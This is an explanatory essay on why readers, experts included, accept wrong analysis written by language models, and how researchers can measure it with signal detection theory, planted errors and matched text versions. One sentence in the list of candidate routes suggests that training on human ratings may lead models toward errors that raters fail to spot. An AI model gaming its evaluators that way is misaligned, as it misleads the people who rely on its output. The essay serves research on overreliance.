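# How AI-written analysis gets past critical readers, and how to identify the cause

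## What it means for AI-written analysis to get past scrutiny

People now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft policy memos, literature reviews, business reports and scientific papers. Some of the resulting analysis is wrong, and readers with the knowledge to find the mistake sometimes accept it anyway. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have offered several explanations. The prose may read so smoothly that it seems true, or the text may look like an expert wrote it. Readers may mistake a long explanation for a sound one, the choice of facts may steer them, or they may not have checked the analysis. All of these are often present in a single case, which makes it hard to tell which one led the reader to accept the mistake.

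In a hypothetical case, a county health department tries text-message reminders at ten of its clinics. An official there receives a six-page memo, written by a language model, recommending that every clinic adopt them. The memo reports that missed appointments at the ten clinics fell from 20% to 14% in a year, and it concludes that the reminders caused the fall. But a table on page five shows that missed appointments also fell from 20% to 14% at the clinics without reminders, so the memo's own numbers don't support its conclusion. The official has a degree in statistics and the training to see this, but she approves the memo.

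### Missing the author, missing the error, failing to act

She may not have realised that a machine wrote the memo. She may not have noticed that the inference fails. Or she may have noticed and signed anyway, because the deadline was that afternoon or because she expected somebody else to fix it. The question of how wrong analysis gets past scrutiny is about the second possibility, the unnoticed error, and research on the other two answers it only in part.

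Readers are poor at spotting machine authorship. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people. Participants rated, on separate scales, whether each text was written by a human or a machine and whether the news was legitimate or fake. They could not reliably distinguish human-written texts from those produced by any of the six models. The separate scales matter because both people and machines can write accurate or inaccurate text. An official who correctly guessed who wrote a memo would still have to check its contents.

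Labels that tell readers a text was written by AI make them warier of every text that carries one, but don't help them pick out the false claims. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels on news headlines lowered readers' ratings of accuracy even when the headlines were true or a person had written them.

Noticing an error and not acting on it is a different problem, with causes such as deadlines and unclear responsibility. The nearest evidence that Zhang and colleagues offer is a finding they cite from Rheu and Cho, that knowing about AI does not reliably lead people to check facts consistently. That finding concerns people who know that models make mistakes in general, rather than people who see a particular mistake and let it through. If researchers record only whether the official approved the memo, they cannot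 tell an error she missed from one she tolerated. They would have to ask her separately what she thought was wrong with it.

### Why readers rely on cues

A *route* is a specific way in which readers come to accept wrong analysis, such as by trusting it because its prose is fluent. Many of the proposed routes depend on a *cue*, which is a feature of a text, other than its evidence and reasoning, that a reader treats as a sign of quality. Examples include polished sentences, a long bibliography and an author's doctorate.

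Readers rely on cues because checking takes time. To verify the memo, the official would have to obtain the appointment records, read any studies it cites and redo the comparison. That could take days, though the memo takes only ten minutes to read. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) use a proposed tax reform to illustrate how widely scrutiny varies. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and recalculates his own taxes under it, while another favours the plan because he trusts the person proposing it. They also quote Miller and colleagues, who had argued that it may be irrational to scrutinise every message because that would leave no time for anything else.

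Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, called the two ends of that range systematic and heuristic processing. A reader in the systematic mode works through the arguments and asks whether they support the conclusion. A reader in the heuristic mode applies a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right", to something easy to see, such as who the source is. The heuristic mode takes less effort but is less reliable, because the reader will accept or reject some conclusions that they would have judged differently after a closer look. Chaiken expected people to use the systematic mode when a correct judgment mattered to them.

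She tested this on 207 undergraduates, who read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should adopt a trimester system. He gave either six arguments or two, and he praised students in some versions and insulted them in others. Some of the students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, while the rest expected to discuss something else. Students who expected the same topic were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, whether the administrator was likable or rude. Students who expected a different topic were persuaded more when he was likable, regardless of how many arguments he gave.

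The experiment measured changes of opinion, so it doesn't show whether the attentive students would have caught a bad argument. Petty and Cacioppo describe *central* and *peripheral* routes to persuasion, which correspond roughly to Chaiken's two modes. (They use "route" more broadly than the definition above, to mean a general mode of judgment.) They list the number of arguments as a peripheral cue, so six arguments might impress a reader because she weighed them or merely because there were six. A long memo could therefore win over careful and careless readers for different reasons.

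Careful reading also depends on ability. In the later version of the theory, a person reads systematically only if she is both able and motivated, and ability includes having the time and the relevant knowledge (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015). Petty and Cacioppo likewise note that a highly motivated reader who lacks the ability may have to rely on the source's credibility. This matters for experts in particular, since an economist reviewing a memo on vaccine trials may be as diligent as ever and still have to judge parts of it by how they look.

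Careful reading doesn't stop these cues from influencing readers. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994), people read a strong, weak or ambiguous message from a source of high or low credibility. When the task seemed unimportant, credibility alone determined their attitudes. When it seemed important and the content plainly contradicted what the source's credibility suggested, the content outweighed credibility. But when the task seemed important and the content was ambiguous, credibility again affected their attitudes, partly by influencing how they thought about the message. Policy analysis is often ambiguous too, so a diligent reader may go through every paragraph of a memo and still resolve each doubtful point in its favour because it looks competent.

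Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, dispute that there are two distinct modes at all. This matters less than it might seem for explaining a missed error, because an experiment can show whether polished prose makes readers miss more mistakes without settling whether one mental process or two produce the effect.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that humans have a set of cognitive mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which guard against misinformation from others. Some of these mechanisms assess whether the speaker is competent and means well, and others assess the content. On this account, a listener tentatively trusts a statement in order to understand it, then accepts it if she finds no reason for doubt. The paper compares this to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because each pays some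 attention to the others.

On this account, simple gullibility is a weak explanation for the official's mistake. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found that people distracted while learning that a statement was false tended to remember it as true, which suggested that people believe first and doubt later. But the statements were of the form "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about Hopi vocabulary, and it made no difference to the participants if they were false. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the procedure with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. An official who must answer for the reminder programme has good reason to be vigilant, but she may not be able to be vigilant about everything. Sperber and colleagues note that matching trust precisely to the speaker, the topic and the circumstances takes mental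 effort, and that people often settle for a general impression of competence.

Such impressions have some basis among people who deal with each other repeatedly, because a colleague who misleads the department damages his own reputation. There is no comparable guarantee when someone passes on a model's memo without reading it.

### How a cue loses its value

Relying on cues was reasonable as long as the cues tracked quality. Suppose that 100 careful and 100 careless writers each produce a report, and that 90 of the careful writers and 20 of the careless ones produce polished text. A reader who picks up one of the 110 polished reports can be 82% sure that a careful writer produced it. If a model then polishes all 200 reports, that figure drops to 50%, and polish no longer helps the reader tell careful writers from careless ones. If she still assumes 82%, she will expect 18 in every 100 polished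 reports to come from careless writers, when the actual number is 50.

The same arithmetic covers the cases in between.

| Who has a model polish their text | Polished, careful writer | Polished, careless writer | Chance that a polished report has a careful writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Half of those whose text would be rough | 95 | 60 | 61% |
| Everybody | 100 | 100 | 50% |
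| Careless writers only | 90 | 100 | 47% |

In the last row, polish has become a slight warning sign. Writers haven't become more careless in any row, so the reports contain the same mistakes as before, but the reader has lost a way of sorting the reports. The 50% also depends on starting with equal numbers of careful and careless writers. If four in five writers were careful, a polished report would still have an 80% chance of coming from a careful writer, but the polish wouldn't affect that chance.

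This pattern fits Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, in which a signal is informative because good candidates can produce it more easily than bad ones. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures how one such signal lost its value on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for coding jobs with a short written proposal. Before LLMs were widely used, a proposal closely tailored to the job indicated that the worker had put in effort, and effort predicted that he would finish the job successfully. Employers valued this, and one standard deviation more tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting his bid by $26. After LLMs spread, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

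However, the employers noticed and became much less willing to pay for tailored proposals, so they did not go on assuming the equivalent of 82%. But they now had less information for choosing workers. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market with no written signals, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Readers of policy analysis may revise their assumptions more slowly than these employers did, because a person who hires a programmer soon finds out whether the code works, while the official who approves the reminder programme may never learn that it does nothing.

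In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2018 to June 2024. They scored the writing's complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough measure of merit. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of LLM help, but a worse chance in papers with them. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

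The study supports the claim that a traditional cue to a paper's merit stopped working. It doesn't show that polished prose fools reviewers. If anything, the data suggest the opposite, because reviewers and editors supplied the measure of merit, and they marked down the complex LLM-assisted papers. Even the finding about the cue is a correlation, based on a method that infers LLM use from abstracts and on models that are now well out of date.

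A useless cue also doesn't mean the work is worse. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 69,209 papers in health informatics. Those with signs of LLM assistance gathered early citations no more slowly than recent papers without them, and appeared on average in journals with higher impact factors. The sample contains only published articles, so it leaves out weak manuscripts that editors rejected, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that citations measure visibility, not scientific quality. Still, distrusting anything that sounds machine-written would replace one poor cue with another. In some fields it would also mean distrusting most of what one reads, as the title of one recent survey suggests (*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, 2026).

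### The candidate routes

The official could have approved the memo for several reasons. Fluent prose is easy to read, and readers may mistake that ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, for a sign of truth. Technical language, citations (including references to papers that do not exist) and a named author may persuade her that someone competent has already checked the analysis. An explanation may satisfy her because it is long, detailed or confidently worded, whether or not it is sound. The framing may put the fall at the ten clinics on the first page and the identical fall elsewhere on the fifth. She may have got out of the habit of checking, in which case the features of this memo hardly matter. The cause may also lie in how the model was trained, because developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and this may favour errors that the raters failed to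 spot.

The same feature can also work in more than one way. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish features that serve as arguments, serve as cues, or change how much scrutiny a message gets. Dense technical vocabulary might impress the official, or it might tire her until she stops following the reasoning. She approves the memo either way, but plainer wording from an equally impressive source would help her follow the reasoning only if the vocabulary had tired her.

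Each of these routes is plausible, but that is not evidence that it operates. Studies that find readers missing errors often leave the cause open. Zhang and colleagues gave 81 people fluent summaries without any indication of what supported them. Fabricated summaries received an average score of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference well within chance. The researchers call this the "Fluency Trap", but the result shows only that readers failed to tell fluent fabrications from true summaries. Attributing that failure to fluency would require testing the same fabrications in rougher prose. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several models over three rounds. They report that as the tasks grew denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers. But the evaluation forms also differed between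 rounds, and the answers combined fluency, tidy structure and plausible citations. Any of these could explain why evaluators accepted the wrong answers, just as any of the routes could explain how the memo got past the official.

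## Measuring how often readers accept wrong analysis

Researchers need to know how often readers accept wrong analysis before they can explain why. To measure this, they must know in advance which texts are wrong, and they must also record how the same readers treat sound analysis. Counting the flawed memos an office approved isn't enough, because an office that approves everything will approve every flawed memo, but so might one whose staff read closely but lack the knowledge to find the flaws.

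### How to run the test

The researcher starts by collecting both correct and incorrect texts. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, three experts and two language models judged ten true and ten false clinical claims, so the researchers could calculate how often each judge recognised true claims and how often each recognised false ones. A test based on the reminder memo might use 40 memos about public health programmes, half of them with conclusions that their own figures don't support. A single memo isn't enough, however many people read it, because the result could reflect some peculiarity of that memo.

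Next, the researcher establishes which texts are right, without relying on the readers in the test or on the model that wrote the texts. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did this well, although it tested an AI reviewer and not people. The reviewer checked briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for one quarter. The correct figures came from the companies' official filings, which were published too late to be in the models' training data. Few policy questions have answers that can be checked so reliably. But even when a question like "Should the county adopt reminders?" has no definite answer, the researcher can test readers on a narrower one that does, such as "Do the figures on page five support the memo's conclusion?"

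The readers and their working conditions should resemble those the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. A statistician with a free afternoon and the appointment records will catch mistakes that an official with ten minutes will miss, so the test needs a realistic time limit and realistic access to sources. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people online, most of whom lacked specialist knowledge of the questions. In the experiments with short-answer trivia, they told participants not to look up the answers. This design suits a study of how people judge an answer from the explanation alone, but not a study of how often professionals miss errors they could have found by checking.

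Each reader then says either whether the analysis is right or whether they would act on it, and how confident they are. The answers to the first two questions can differ, since a doctor may believe a finding but have no use for it. Research on *overreliance*, which means following an AI system's output when it is wrong, supports asking about action. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as a behaviour and distinguishes it from trust, which is a state of mind. Whichever question the researcher uses, she should also ask anyone who rejects a text what is wrong with it. Otherwise a reader who rejects the reminder memo because he dislikes text messages will get credit for spotting the faulty inference.

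### Planted errors and natural errors

The researcher can get wrong texts by putting a known mistake, called a *planted error*, into a sound text, or by collecting texts in which models made mistakes without being asked to.

A researcher who plants an error in a text knows exactly where it is. In *Counting the Bandages*, each draft contained either no defect or one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier period, from another company or with two digits swapped. A simple program could then check whether the final brief still contained the wrong figure. Planting errors also lets researchers compare two versions of a text that differ only in the error, so the topic and difficulty stay the same.

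The same method works with people. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians reviewing the messages caught between a quarter and a third of the factual errors, and about the same proportion of the omissions. These figures don't measure how often the physicians objected to something that was correct.

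Errors that researchers plant to test readers may not resemble the errors that models make. A figure changed by hand may contradict the next sentence, which makes it easier to catch, whereas a model that makes a mistake often goes on to write an explanation that fits it. The kinds of error may also differ. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared 70 AI-written texts for consent forms with 70 written by physicians. Reviewers found invented content in 19 of the AI-written texts and in none of the physicians' texts, while omissions were more common in the physicians' texts (14 versus 6). A researcher who planted only wrong numbers would learn little about how readers respond to invented content.

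Studies can avoid this problem by using errors the model made on its own. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors and others from a language model, and physicians had already labelled the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as favourably as the doctors' answers.

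This design is weak because somebody has to find the natural errors first. If a mistake fools the physicians who label the texts, they label that text correct, and a reader who accepts it is scored as correct too, so the study leaves out some of the most deceptive errors. Models are also more likely to make mistakes on hard questions, where readers know less, so readers may miss natural errors because of the subject rather than the writing. One remedy is to collect natural errors, confirm them against records, and then write a corrected version of each text that changes only the mistake.

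### Separating discrimination from acceptance bias

The researcher calculates two rates from the readers' judgments. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of right texts that readers accepted, and the *false acceptance rate*, F, is the share of wrong texts that they accepted. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology since the 1960s, uses these rates to measure separately how well readers tell right texts from wrong ones and how readily they accept texts in general.

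The theory assumes that each text gives the reader a weaker or stronger impression of soundness. Correct texts tend to give a stronger impression than wrong ones, but some wrong texts seem sounder than some correct ones. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the curve for correct texts further along the scale. The reader sets a threshold and accepts every text whose impression exceeds it.

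*Discrimination*, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. We can't observe readers' impressions directly, but we can calculate both numbers from the two acceptance rates. Suppose readers accept 84% of the right texts. In a bell curve, 84% of cases lie above a point one standard deviation below the peak, so the threshold is one standard deviation below the peak for right texts. If the same readers accept 16% of the wrong texts, the threshold is also one standard deviation above the peak for wrong texts. The peaks are therefore two standard deviations apart with the threshold midway between them, so d′ is 2 and c is 0.

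The function z does this conversion for any rate. It turns 84% into 1, 50% into 0 and 16% into −1. The general formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of zero means readers accept wrong texts as often as right ones. A negative c means the threshold lies below the midpoint, so readers lean towards accepting (*acceptance bias*), while a positive c means they lean towards rejecting. Some researchers treat the error as the thing to detect and count a rejection as the "yes" response. That leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so comparing two studies requires knowing which convention each one uses.

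If a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, its z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of texts, so readers who accept all 20 right texts have a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses this correction, which it takes from Stanislaw and Todorov.

The false acceptance rate can mislead on its own. Suppose two teams each review 100 sound memos and 100 flawed ones.

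| | Sound memos accepted | Flawed memos accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 90 | 30 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Team B | 40 | 30 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Team A, after a model polishes all the memos | 95 | 45 | 1.77 | −0.76 |

Both teams accept 30% of the flawed memos, but Team A is fairly good at telling sound memos from flawed ones, while Team B can barely tell them apart and rejects most of what it reads. A study that reported only that acceptance rate would make the teams look equally vigilant. Advice to be more suspicious would make Team B reject even more good work. Team B needs more knowledge of the subject, or more time.

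The last row has the opposite pattern. After the polishing, Team A accepts 50% more flawed memos, but its discrimination has hardly changed. The polish has made the team more willing to accept all memos, including sound ones it used to reject. A study that tested only flawed memos could not distinguish this from the team getting worse at spotting errors.

These calculations assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which is often false. Researchers can test this by collecting confidence ratings and plotting a line whose slope is 1 when the widths match. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reports slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 for language models judging facts, and gives a typical value of about 0.80 for human memory tests. When the widths differ, moving the threshold alone can change d′ slightly. So if two groups have very different acceptance rates, a small difference in d′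 is weak evidence that one group reads better.

### Twenty physicians and four abstracts each

A 2026 survey in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* provides enough data to do the calculation for experts. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the researchers recruited 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each physician read four abstracts, or summaries of scientific papers, written by GPT-5. Two made accurate claims, and two made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The false claims were planted, but they also resemble natural errors because the model wrote the surrounding text to fit them.

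The physicians said they would act on the abstract in 31 of the 40 ratings of valid abstracts (H = 77.5%) and in 23 of the 40 ratings of false ones (F = 57.5%). The z values are 0.76 and 0.19, so d′ is about 0.57 and c is about −0.47. The physicians were only slightly able to tell valid abstracts from false ones, and they leaned towards acting on whatever they read. If the bell-curve assumption holds, a d′ of 0.57 means that a randomly chosen valid abstract would make a stronger impression than a randomly chosen false one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

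The physicians also gave true and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88), precision (3.15 and 2.93), structure (3.23 and 3.20) and grammar (3.40 and 3.43). None of the differences was statistically significant. Abstracts the physicians would act on scored clearly higher for accuracy, precision and structure than those they would not act on, but no higher for grammar.

Yesil concludes that polished writing tricked the physicians, but the survey can't establish that because no physician saw the same false claim in a rougher abstract. The link between structure and intent could also run the other way, since a physician who has decided that a finding is useful may then judge its presentation more favorably. The grammar result doesn't show that grammar is unimportant either. One model wrote all the abstracts, so the grammar may have varied too little to affect anyone's decision.

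The estimate of d′ is imprecise. Treating the 80 ratings as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 1.15, which is compatible with anything from no discrimination to a moderate amount. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each physician contributed four ratings and those are not independent. The small number of texts adds more uncertainty. If all 20 physicians read the same two false abstracts, one unusually convincing abstract could account for much of the result.

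Pooling everyone's answers can also hide differences between readers. Suppose that ten of the physicians would act on every abstract, while the other ten would act on 11 of their combined 20 valid abstracts and 3 of their combined 20 false ones. The totals would still be 31 valid and 23 false, but the first ten would have no discrimination and the other ten would have a d′ of about 1.16. Each physician gave only four ratings, which is too few to calculate a reliable d′ for each one and check for such differences.

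Finally, the survey recorded what physicians said they would do. In a hospital they might consult a colleague or read the full paper before changing a patient's treatment, and in a busy hour they might read less carefully than they did for the survey. Some of the nine refusals to act on valid abstracts may have been for reasons other than doubt about the claims.

### Confidence and the calibration gap

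A yes-or-no judgment doesn't distinguish a reader who is barely persuaded from one who is certain. Confidence ratings do, and they allow a second way of measuring discrimination. The researcher pairs every right text with every wrong one and counts how often the right one received the higher rating. That share is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. It is 0.5 when readers are guessing and 1 when they rate every right text above every wrong one. It doesn't depend on where readers set their threshold for accepting.

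Steyvers and colleagues measured the *calibration gap*, the difference between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's confidence to be the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They then showed people the question and the model's explanation, but not that probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In the paper's illustration, the model assigns its answer a probability of 46%, while the reader thinks it is 95% likely to be correct.

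Steyvers and colleagues sorted many answers into bands by confidence and measured the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They did this once with the readers' confidence and once with the model's, and the gap was much larger for the readers.

The calibration gap does not measure how often readers accept wrong answers. If a model and its readers are both 90% confident in a set of answers, and only 60% of the answers are right, the gap is zero even though the readers are overconfident by 30 points. Good calibration against the truth isn't enough either. As Cacioli points out, the usual calibration scores mix discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, with a general tendency towards confidence or caution. If 55% of a model's answers are right, a reader who says "55%" every time is perfectly calibrated on average but shows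 no discrimination. A study of false acceptance should therefore report discrimination alongside any calibration score.

### Instructions, rare errors and disputed answers

Readers behave differently when they know that a test is about errors. HotNews.ro's *Radiografii false făcute de AI* describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries examined 264 X-rays, half of them generated by AI tools. Before learning the study's purpose, only 41% of the radiologists noticed that some images were artificial. Once told, the radiologists classified 75% of the images correctly on average. The first figure is a share of radiologists and the second is a share of images, so the difference between them isn't the size of the effect. The study also tested whether radiologists could recognise AI-generated images, not whether they could judge if an analysis is sound. Even so, it suggests that readers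 asked to "find the mistakes in this memo" would accept wrong analysis much less often than readers asked to "tell us whether to adopt this programme".

A researcher can first ask readers to make an ordinary decision based on a set of memos, then tell them that some of the memos contain errors and ask them to look again. Readers who now find the mistake were able to spot it but weren't looking for it. If they still can't find it, the problem is their knowledge, their time or the text itself.

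The share of wrong texts in an experiment can also affect the results. Experiments often use far more errors than readers meet at work, because researchers can measure how often readers accept errors only when readers see them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and three of the six contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A doctor who finds a serious mistake in the first or second case will probably read the next one with more suspicion.

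In principle, the share of wrong texts shouldn't affect d′ or c because, as *Represented but misread* (2026) notes, both rates are calculated within one class of text. But people change their behaviour when targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which undergraduates classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy, knowing what share of each batch was cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed a smaller proportion of them and raised more false alarms, as expected if they had moved their threshold.

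Having more people check did not solve the problem. Epping and colleagues simulated panels by taking the majority view of seven judgments. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, these panels missed more of the cancerous cells than individuals did. A majority vote makes a miss more likely when each person is already more likely than not to miss.

In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the cells in the main task were cancerous, but the share varied among the practice images, on which workers received feedback. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the main task when half of their practice images were cancerous than when 20% were. So the errors people have recently encountered affect how they judge new material, even when that material is the same.

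If readers of analysis respond in the same way, a study in which half the texts are wrong will underestimate the share of errors that get past them at work, where perhaps one text in 20 is wrong. This extrapolates from cell images, which people classify at a glance, to documents that take minutes to read. A researcher could test it directly by giving similar readers the same flawed memos mixed with different numbers of sound ones. The test would need many ratings, because when one memo in 20 is flawed, only 40 of every 800 ratings are of flawed memos.

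The share of false abstracts also changes what a result means in practice. In the German survey, 23 of the 54 decisions to act, or 43%, rested on a false abstract, but half the abstracts were false. If only 5% had been false and the physicians had accepted each kind at the same rate, about 4% of their decisions to act would have rested on a false one. The 43% therefore reflects the mix of abstracts in the survey as much as it reflects the physicians.

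The last distortion comes from the answer key, because experts don't always agree on which texts are wrong. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports how pairs of reviewers judged 292 letters that a language model had written for patients leaving a Dutch hospital. Both reviewers trusted 249 letters, both rejected 9, and they disagreed about the other 34. The share of untrustworthy letters is therefore 3% if both reviewers must reject a letter and 15% if one rejection is enough. Even when two reviewers agree, they can overlook the same mistake.

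Errors in the answer key make readers look worse than they are. Suppose one in ten of the memos labeled sound for Team A was really flawed, and one in ten of those labeled flawed was really sound. The team would appear to accept 84% of sound memos and 36% of flawed ones, and its d′ would fall from 1.81 to 1.35, even though it had read no less accurately. Researchers can limit the effect of these errors by scoring individual claims instead of whole documents, and by reporting results with and without the disputed cases.

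Some questions have no agreed answer to score readers against. Ibrahim and colleagues make this point about life choices and ethical judgments, where they argue that overreliance is harder to detect and may matter more. Policy memos often mix such questions with factual ones. A researcher can check clinic records to see whether missed appointments fell by the same amount at the clinics without reminders. But whether a small improvement would justify the cost depends partly on what else the county could do with the money, and a reader who disagrees with the researcher about that hasn't missed an error.

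## Testing one feature of a text at a time

A false acceptance rate doesn't show why readers missed the errors. To find out whether polished prose was responsible, a researcher needs to know how readers would have judged the same memo in rougher prose. A reader who has seen one version can't judge the other afresh, so the researcher has to compare judgements from different readers or about different memos. The comparison is fair only if the polished and rough memos are otherwise alike.

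### Writing the versions

She starts by writing *content-matched versions*, texts with the same claims, evidence and errors that differ in only one feature. For the reminder memo, she could write a plain version and a polished one. Both would draw the same faulty conclusion about the reminders and include the table on page five that undermines it.

Asking a language model for the polished version is easy, but the model will change other things too. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that LLM rewrites of human texts tended to be shorter and used longer, rarer words. If readers accepted more of the rewritten memos, the cause could be the polish, the brevity or the vocabulary. The model might also correct the faulty inference or soften "caused" to "may have contributed to", so that the polished memo no longer contains the same error.

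In *RATE*, a study of reward models (programs that score a language model's answers in place of human raters), Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that when they asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, it nearly always corrected the typos as well. To keep this from affecting the comparison, they had the model rewrite a positive text as negative, then rewrite that version as positive, and compared the two rewrites, neither of which had typos. A researcher studying polish could likewise have a model roughen a polished memo and then polish the result, and show readers only the two rewrites.

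The method works if the model makes the same unwanted changes in both directions. That is doubtful for polish because a model may cut words when it polishes and add them when it roughens. Reber and colleagues also tested the method on reward models, not human readers. So the researcher would still have to compare the length, vocabulary and layout of the two rewrites and correct the differences by hand.

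Correcting statistically for unintended changes to a text is difficult. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) changed features of a text by adjusting a model's internal activity while it wrote. They warn that even this is rarely "surgical", because other features usually change too. An analyst could try to control for these side effects by including a detailed numerical description of each text. But a sufficiently detailed description also reveals which version the text is, which leaves no comparable texts across versions. A less detailed description avoids this problem but misses some of the side effects. Feldman and colleagues propose first removing the information about the intended change from the description, which reduced the error in their simulations.

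### Checking the versions

People who don't know the purpose of the study then check that both memos have the same content. One judge lists the claims, figures and qualifications in the plain memo, and another looks for each of them in the polished one. Judges who know what the error is confirm that it appears in both versions and that both give readers the same information for finding it. If the table is moved to an appendix in the polished version, the versions don't match, even though every number is still there.

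The researcher also needs to confirm that readers notice the difference she intended. A separate group can rate how smoothly each version reads. If they notice no difference, an experiment that finds no effect hasn't tested polish. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested labels saying who wrote a comment, and only 415 of the 505 participants could correctly identify the label they had been shown.

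Readers may also perceive differences that the researcher did not intend. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that calling an imaginary country "a democracy" also changes people's beliefs about where it is. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, since everyone who reads the word may draw the same inference. They found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed. They recommend *placebo tests*, which ask readers about things that the change should not have affected. A researcher studying polish could ask readers whether they think the memo went through legal review, or how large they think the department is.

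Readers of the polished memo may infer that its author is competent and accept the memo for that reason. This doesn't spoil the experiment if the researcher claims only that polish raises acceptance, since the inference is one way polish could do so. But it is a rival explanation if she claims that ease of reading is itself persuasive.

Dafoe and colleagues tested three ways of preventing unwanted inferences. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Stating background details helped with those details and closely related ones, but not with others. Describing a scenario in which chance determined the attribute tended to help with all kinds of details. For the memos, the researcher could say that the county had one copy editor and drew lots to decide which memos he edited. Readers would then have no reason to think the polished memos came from better analysts, although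 the story may draw their attention to the polish.

Next, she assigns the versions at random. Each memo should appear in every version, and no reader should see two versions of the same memo. If the polished memos were about vaccines and the plain ones about parking, she couldn't separate the effect of polish from the effect of the subject. Nahar and colleagues did something similar by building paired sets from the same news articles. An article that came with a sound comment in one set came with a fallacious comment in the other.

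### Crossing the feature with correctness

The researcher also needs polished and plain versions of sound memos. To make the reminder memo sound, she could change the table on page five so that missed appointments stayed at 20% at the clinics without reminders. Each memo then has four versions (plain and sound, plain and unsound, polished and sound, polished and unsound), which gives the experiment a two-by-two design.

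Suppose polish raises the false acceptance rate from 45% to 60%. As with Team A, the acceptance rate for sound memos shows whether readers have become worse at telling sound memos from flawed ones or more willing to accept any memo.

| | Right memos accepted | Wrong memos accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain memos | 75% | 45% | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| Polished memos, if readers only become readier to accept | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 |
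| Polished memos, if readers get worse at telling right from wrong | 75% | 60% | 0.42 | −0.46 |

If polish has only made readers more willing to accept a memo, they could undo the effect by applying a stricter standard to polished memos. If it has made them worse at telling sound memos from wrong ones, a stricter standard would lead them to reject more of the wrong memos but also more sound ones than before, so they would do better to read the plain version.

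In statistics, an *interaction* means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Here, it means polish affects wrong memos differently from right ones. The source-label experiment found a clear interaction, in which labels naming a human author made fallacious comments seem sounder but hardly affected sound ones.

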